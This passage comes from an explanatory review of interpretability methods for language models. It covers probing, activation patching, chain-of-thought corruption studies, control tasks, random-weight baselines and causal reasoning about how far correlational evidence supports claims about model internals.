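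The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 40 points even before the model had mentioned any option, so it was not simply copying the text. On questions with suitable positions both before and after the model first named its final answer, the probe's accuracy was 73% before that mention and 90% after it. When the model got the question wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it is unlikely that the probe had learned to solve the questions by itself.

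We can't tell why the two results differ, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed at once. The change of model alone is unlikely to explain it. In a later, exploratory analysis, the results for Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer on MMLU questions in one layer, although they had favoured the next mention on DecisionDepth. Han and colleagues tried to test both models on both tasks in the same way, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. They rightly treat this as a failure of the probes rather than evidence that the information was missing.

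The two targets are also hard to compare because the final answer stays the same throughout a chain, while the next mention keeps changing. A probe that reads the whole chain has to identify only one letter per question to predict the final answer, but it has to follow the text to predict the next mention. The larger margin for the final answer therefore does not show that the model stores more information about it.

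Han and colleagues also tried to test whether changing what the probe reads would change the model's answer. They first checked their method by steering the hidden state towards a different candidate at the point where the model gives its answer. This changed none of 400 answers. Because the method failed where it should have worked most easily, they draw no conclusion from it.

They then replaced the whole hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from just before another candidate's name in the same chain. The model then named the second candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the new state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. This suggests that the model can name a different candidate next without changing its final answer. The evidence is limited because a state from just before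 a name should be able to produce that name, and the model could still use the rest of the problem to reach the right answer. The researchers call the experiment exploratory and did not decide in advance how small an effect would count as none.

The two interventions used the same layer but would have led to opposite conclusions about whether the state matters. Without the failed check, a reader might have taken the steering result as evidence that the state doesn't matter.

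### Changing the written steps

Researchers can also intervene on the text. In a corruption study, they put errors into one part of a finished chain, give the chain back to the model and see whether its answer changes. If errors in a step make the answer wrong, the step seems important.

Garcia showed that errors late in a chain of thought can greatly reduce accuracy because the chain states its answer there, so a large drop doesn't establish that the model does its essential work in the last steps. Many chains in maths benchmarks end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Errors in the last third of such chains reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third made almost no difference. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept the rest of the reasoning, errors in the last third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%, slightly less than errors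 in the middle third did.

Another experiment combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

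The models hardly needed correct reasoning when the answer line was correct, but correct steps raised accuracy by 38 and 31 points when it was wrong. The models could evidently use the steps, but they usually copied the answer if the text supplied one.

This also affects forced answers, because a model that has already written a provisional result may simply repeat it when forced to answer. A long series of identical forced answers could then show only that the text contains an answer, which the model might still revise after further checks. Researchers should therefore record when each answer first appears in the text and analyse the positions before that separately, as Han and colleagues did for Qwen3-8B.

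Both the content and the position of a written answer affect whether the model follows it. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-7B the same wrong answer either at the end of the reasoning or in a header before the question. The model followed it in 59% of cases when it came last and in 2% when it came first. Qwen 2.5-3B also followed a wrong answer 69% of the time when it read its own chains of thought with the final answer replaced.

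Removing the answer line has side effects. In one version, Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence mostly avoided this, but the model's accuracy before any corruption was still only 27%, compared with 61% with the answer line. Garcia therefore analysed the 76 problems that the model solved with both endings. On these, errors in the last third reduced accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 points without it. This comparison is fairer, but it covers only about a quarter of the problems.

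The effect was much weaker in larger models. On the same version of the test, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong answer line in 59% of cases with 7 billion parameters, 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion. Without an answer line, the largest model solved all 100 problems, and errors in any third of the reasoning reduced its accuracy by at most 2 points. But the same model solved only 30% of the problems without any reasoning, so the small drop does not show that the reasoning was unnecessary when it was first written. A capable model can notice an error in a finished chain and recalculate, or work out the answer from the intact parts.

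## How much weight should a correlational finding carry?

Reading a model's internal states supports different claims than changing them does. Joshi and colleagues sort these claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which arranges questions about cause and effect on three rungs. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

### Pearl's ladder

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the country where a French singer was born, and it answers "Paris".

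| Rung | Question | How researchers can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do high scores for France go with high scores for Paris? | Read both from ordinary runs |
| Intervention | If France becomes China inside the model, does the answer usually become "Beijing"? | Swap the two and run the rest of the model |
| Counterfactual | In this particular run, would the answer have been different if France had scored lower? | Reconstruct the run with only that score changed |

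Regressions, rank correlations, probes and the logit lens all belong to the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. The two higher rungs, interventions and counterfactuals, are easy to confuse. An intervention measures the average effect of a change over a set of prompts, while a counterfactual concerns how a single past run would have turned out if something had been different. Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: infer from the run which conditions produced it, change one quantity, and calculate the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that most "counterfactual" claims about language models rest on the second step alone.

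They may overstate how hard it is to answer counterfactual questions, the top rung of the causal ladder. A doctor can't give the same patient two different treatments at the same moment, but a researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights twice, so few conditions are unknown. It is harder to decide what to hold fixed. For example, if the researcher removes the score for France and a later layer can compensate, the result depends on whether the researcher lets that layer change.

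To measure how often papers claim more than their methods support, the same researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could be read as a claim on a higher rung than the method supported. The share fell to 47% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Of the 36 claims that rested on observation alone, 23 used top-rung words such as "encodes" or "represents".

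The exact share depends heavily on what words such as "encodes" mean. When seven language models reclassified the claims using fixed instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The instructions put "encodes" on the top rung, but many researchers use it to mean only that something is decodable. The paper's checklist for authors also treats it as a claim about association. Joshi and colleagues say that their results concern language and do not show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

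### What the evidence can determine

The question "Does the model use the country?" is too vague to answer by measurement. A researcher first has to choose an estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if it were known exactly. It could be β, the share of the capital's score that comes through the country scores, or it could be how often swapping France for China makes the model answer "Beijing". R² measures only prediction on ordinary prompts, so even a very precise estimate of it doesn't establish whether the model uses the country.

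An estimand is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. In the common-cause example, the matrix Q that links countries with capitals is identifiable from ordinary prompts, but β is not.

The values of β that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class, which a different kind of test can narrow. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In the Dallas example, where Austin starts with a score of 6, swapping Texas for California changes the answer to "Sacramento" whenever β is above one half, so a researcher who records only the new answer learns only that β is in that range. If the researcher also measures Sacramento's score and finds 4, β must be two thirds.

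Some interventions give results that fit more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example with an input that is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A and B could represent the stepwise and direct routes from Dallas to Austin. Setting B to 0 leaves the output correct, so A alone seems to explain it. But setting A to 0 also leaves the output correct, so B alone seems to explain it just as well. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help choose between them, because they are equally simple.

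A better test is to set A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, whereas an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. The reverse test rules out an explanation that contains only A, so the model must have both routes. The interventions to try are obvious here, but finding them in a large network is an open problem because a second route may be active only for some prompts.

### Controls for probes

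Research on probes has concentrated on the narrower problem of telling whether a high score reflects the model or the probe. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set and trained probes of the same kind to predict it. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random labels.

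A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network was right 97.3% and 92.8% of the time, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising words.

The control also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because the word is easier to recognise there. Inferring an order of computation from the layers where probes succeed therefore requires checking whether word recognition explains their success.

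For two-hop questions, a similar control could show whether the probe performs the second hop itself, like the probe that learns to link Dallas with Austin. If a probe seems to read calling codes from a middle layer, researchers could give each country a random code, the same for everyone born there, and retrain the probe. If it did equally well, its success with real codes would be no evidence that the layer contained them. If the random codes were instead assigned to individual people, no probe could predict the code for a new person, so the original probe would seem highly selective for a trivial reason. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them.

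Low selectivity is a warning, but it does not prove that the probe memorised the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe for that task only memorises.

Newer work adapts the control to written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes with the labels shuffled among states at the same position. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a successful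 state above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

### Comparison with an untrained model

A different control replaces the model instead of the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of tests. The equivalent for language models is to apply a reading method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If *k* of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

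p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 0.048 if none of them matches the trained model.

Probes trained on the hidden states of BERT, a language model from Google, classified film reviews as positive or negative much better than guessing at every layer. But a statistical test could not distinguish their results at any layer from those of probes trained on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. The words of a review are still partly recoverable after random layers have mixed them, and words such as "terrible" are often enough for a probe to classify the review.

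In another experiment, closer to the birthplace questions, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The vectors for the place names alone gave an R² of about 0.45, before any layer had processed them. With random layers on top, R² was still about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers did better, by a clear margin in the final layers, so they had added some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

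Shalev and colleagues could run the same check on their regressions by keeping the vectors for the celebrities' names and randomising the layers above them. Any R² that remained would come from the names themselves, such as a surname like Ramirez. Like the other controls, passing this check would show that training had added information about countries, but not that the model used it.

### Decodability and use

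Belinkov attributes the gap between what probes can decode and what models use to the way researchers build probes. They train the model first and the probe afterwards, and they score the probe without regard to the task the model was trained for. One study in his review trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' hidden states.

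Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the information a probe finds by removing that information. They trained a linear probe on BERT's hidden states and removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new probes trained on what was left, until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered states and, as a control, from states with the same number of random directions removed.

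| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT, unaltered | BERT without the property | BERT without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could find the boundaries of phrases fairly well, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing information about parts of speech was far more damaging than removing random directions, so the predictions did depend on that information. Joshi and colleagues describe the effect for parts of speech as minimal, but that is true only of the phrase boundaries. We can conclude much less from the result for grammatical relations, because the procedure removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 numbers, and removing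 that many at random was almost as destructive.

Even the result for phrase boundaries depends on the setting. In the tests above, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that it may use them in earlier layers than the one they altered.

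Across six properties, the correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction was close to zero. With so few properties, this result is compatible with a strong relation in either direction, so it does not establish the reported conclusion that the two are unrelated. A safer conclusion is that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses the property, as the phrase boundaries show.

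### Weighing the evidence with numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a finding should change a belief. If "routed" means that the model's answer depends on the intermediate answer, then

new odds = old odds × P(result | routed) / P(result | not routed)

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that the answer is routed through the intermediate answer. Close agreement has a probability of 0.9 if it is and 0.6 if it is not, because other explanations, such as a common cause, often produce agreement too. A successful swap has a probability of 0.8 if the answer is routed this way and 0.05 if it is not. These numbers are only illustrative.

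| What the researcher finds | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the answer is routed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Agreement, then a successful swap | 1.5 × 16 | 0.96 |
| Agreement, then a failed swap | 1.5 × 0.21 | 0.24 |
| No agreement | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Nearly all of the increase in probability comes from the swap, which would raise it from 0.50 to 0.94 even without correlational evidence. The weight of a successful swap depends on how well the researcher has ruled out accidental successes. If a swap could also succeed 20% of the time through a route that the model does not normally use, the probability after agreement and a successful swap would be 0.86.

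Repeating the correlational study on new prompts may not reach the same level, because the studies share their alternative explanations. Eight studies would reach 0.96 only if each independently multiplied the odds by 1.5. Suppose instead that the 0.6 probability of agreement under the alternative explanations is an average over two equally likely cases: a common cause, which produces agreement with probability 0.9, and everything else, which produces it with probability 0.3. A second study that finds agreement then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.60 to 0.64, and a third raises it to 0.66. Further studies cannot raise it above 0.67.

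The first few studies make explanations other than routing and a common cause unlikely. Those two predict agreement equally well, so further agreement does not favour either. A better control, such as comparing countries with unrelated words, would count against the other explanations much faster than another set of prompts would, but it would not count against a common cause that involves countries.

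### What correlational work is good for

In the example, finding no agreement lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20, a larger change than finding agreement produces. A correlational study can therefore be more informative when its prediction fails, as long as the reading method would have detected the intermediate answer. For example, the reversed order of numeric country codes in Llama-2-7B counts against distributional reasoning, and Shalev and colleagues found it without any intervention.

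Reading also takes much less compute than intervening. Shalev and colleagues could read the scores of all 117 countries at every layer with one forward pass per prompt, or 6,547 passes per model. Changing each country separately at a single layer would take about 766,000 passes. It makes sense to read first and intervene where the readings suggest something is happening, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their swaps. Readability can be a useful guide, though it isn't proof. Belinkov cites one study in which models' predictions tended to follow the properties that probes could extract most easily.

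*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes strict statistical standards, but the paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

For some purposes, prediction is enough. A developer who wants to stop a model's reasoning early needs to know how often stopping would change the answer or make it wrong, and can measure this on finished chains. The developer doesn't need to know whether the probe detects a decision or something that accompanies one. That distinction matters to a researcher who wants to say when the model decided, because Han and colleagues showed that a probe may detect only the candidate the model is about to name.

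In 2025, Nanda and colleagues made a more general case for this attitude, known as pragmatic interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge a method by how well it does on those tasks rather than by internal measures, such as how well it reconstructs hidden states. A known problem with internal measures is that a method can score well on them while revealing little about what the model has learned.

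Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is useful only if it carries over to other conditions. A method may succeed for a reason that holds in the test but not in use. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into simpler parts. These probes failed when the data changed.

Suppose a company uses the country scores in a model's middle layer to predict which capital the model will name in answer to a two-hop question. On ordinary questions, this works whether or not the model uses those scores. Then users start to add irrelevant remarks, such as that they are writing from Italy. If a remark raises Italy's score and the model uses the country scores, Rome's score rises too, and the prediction stays accurate. But if the model has a separate direct route to the capital, Rome's score may not change, and then the prediction fails.

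The company could have discovered this without causal analysis by testing the predictor on questions with irrelevant remarks. Knowing the mechanism helps most with changes that nobody thought to test, but it is no guarantee either, because an intervention that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. The pragmatic view seems right for a predictor whose conditions of use are known and easy to sample. Causal evidence matters more when conditions may change in unknown ways or when mistakes would be serious.

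### The least evidence for each claim

The following table lists the claims that researchers most often make about intermediate answers, with the least evidence that each one needs.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| The intermediate answer is decodable | A reading method recovers it on new prompts, and does better than the same method with random labels, random weights or unrelated words |
| It predicts the final answer | Predictions on new prompts beat a simple baseline, such as the most common answer, under the conditions in which people will use them |
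| The model uses it | Changing it changes the final answer or its score more than random changes of the same size do |
| The model reasons in sequential hops | Swapping it produces the final answer that belongs to the new value, for several different second steps, and the inserted state did not already contain that answer |
| The model carries parallel candidates | Within single prompts, raising and lowering a candidate that is not in the lead moves the score of its own final answer while the leader stays in place |
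| This is the model's general mechanism | The same interventions work on new question types and phrasings, and researchers have measured how much of the answer comes through other routes |

The rows do not form a strict sequence. A model may use an intermediate answer that no current method can decode, so a failed probe does not rule out any of the claims in later rows. Evidence for sequential hops, such as a successful swap of the leading country, is also not evidence for parallel candidates.

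The claim about a general mechanism is the hardest to support because it needs evidence about routes the researchers were not looking for. The main route for answering questions about countries may also contribute little to answering questions about years. A claim limited to the question types and models tested needs much less evidence and is often all a study requires.
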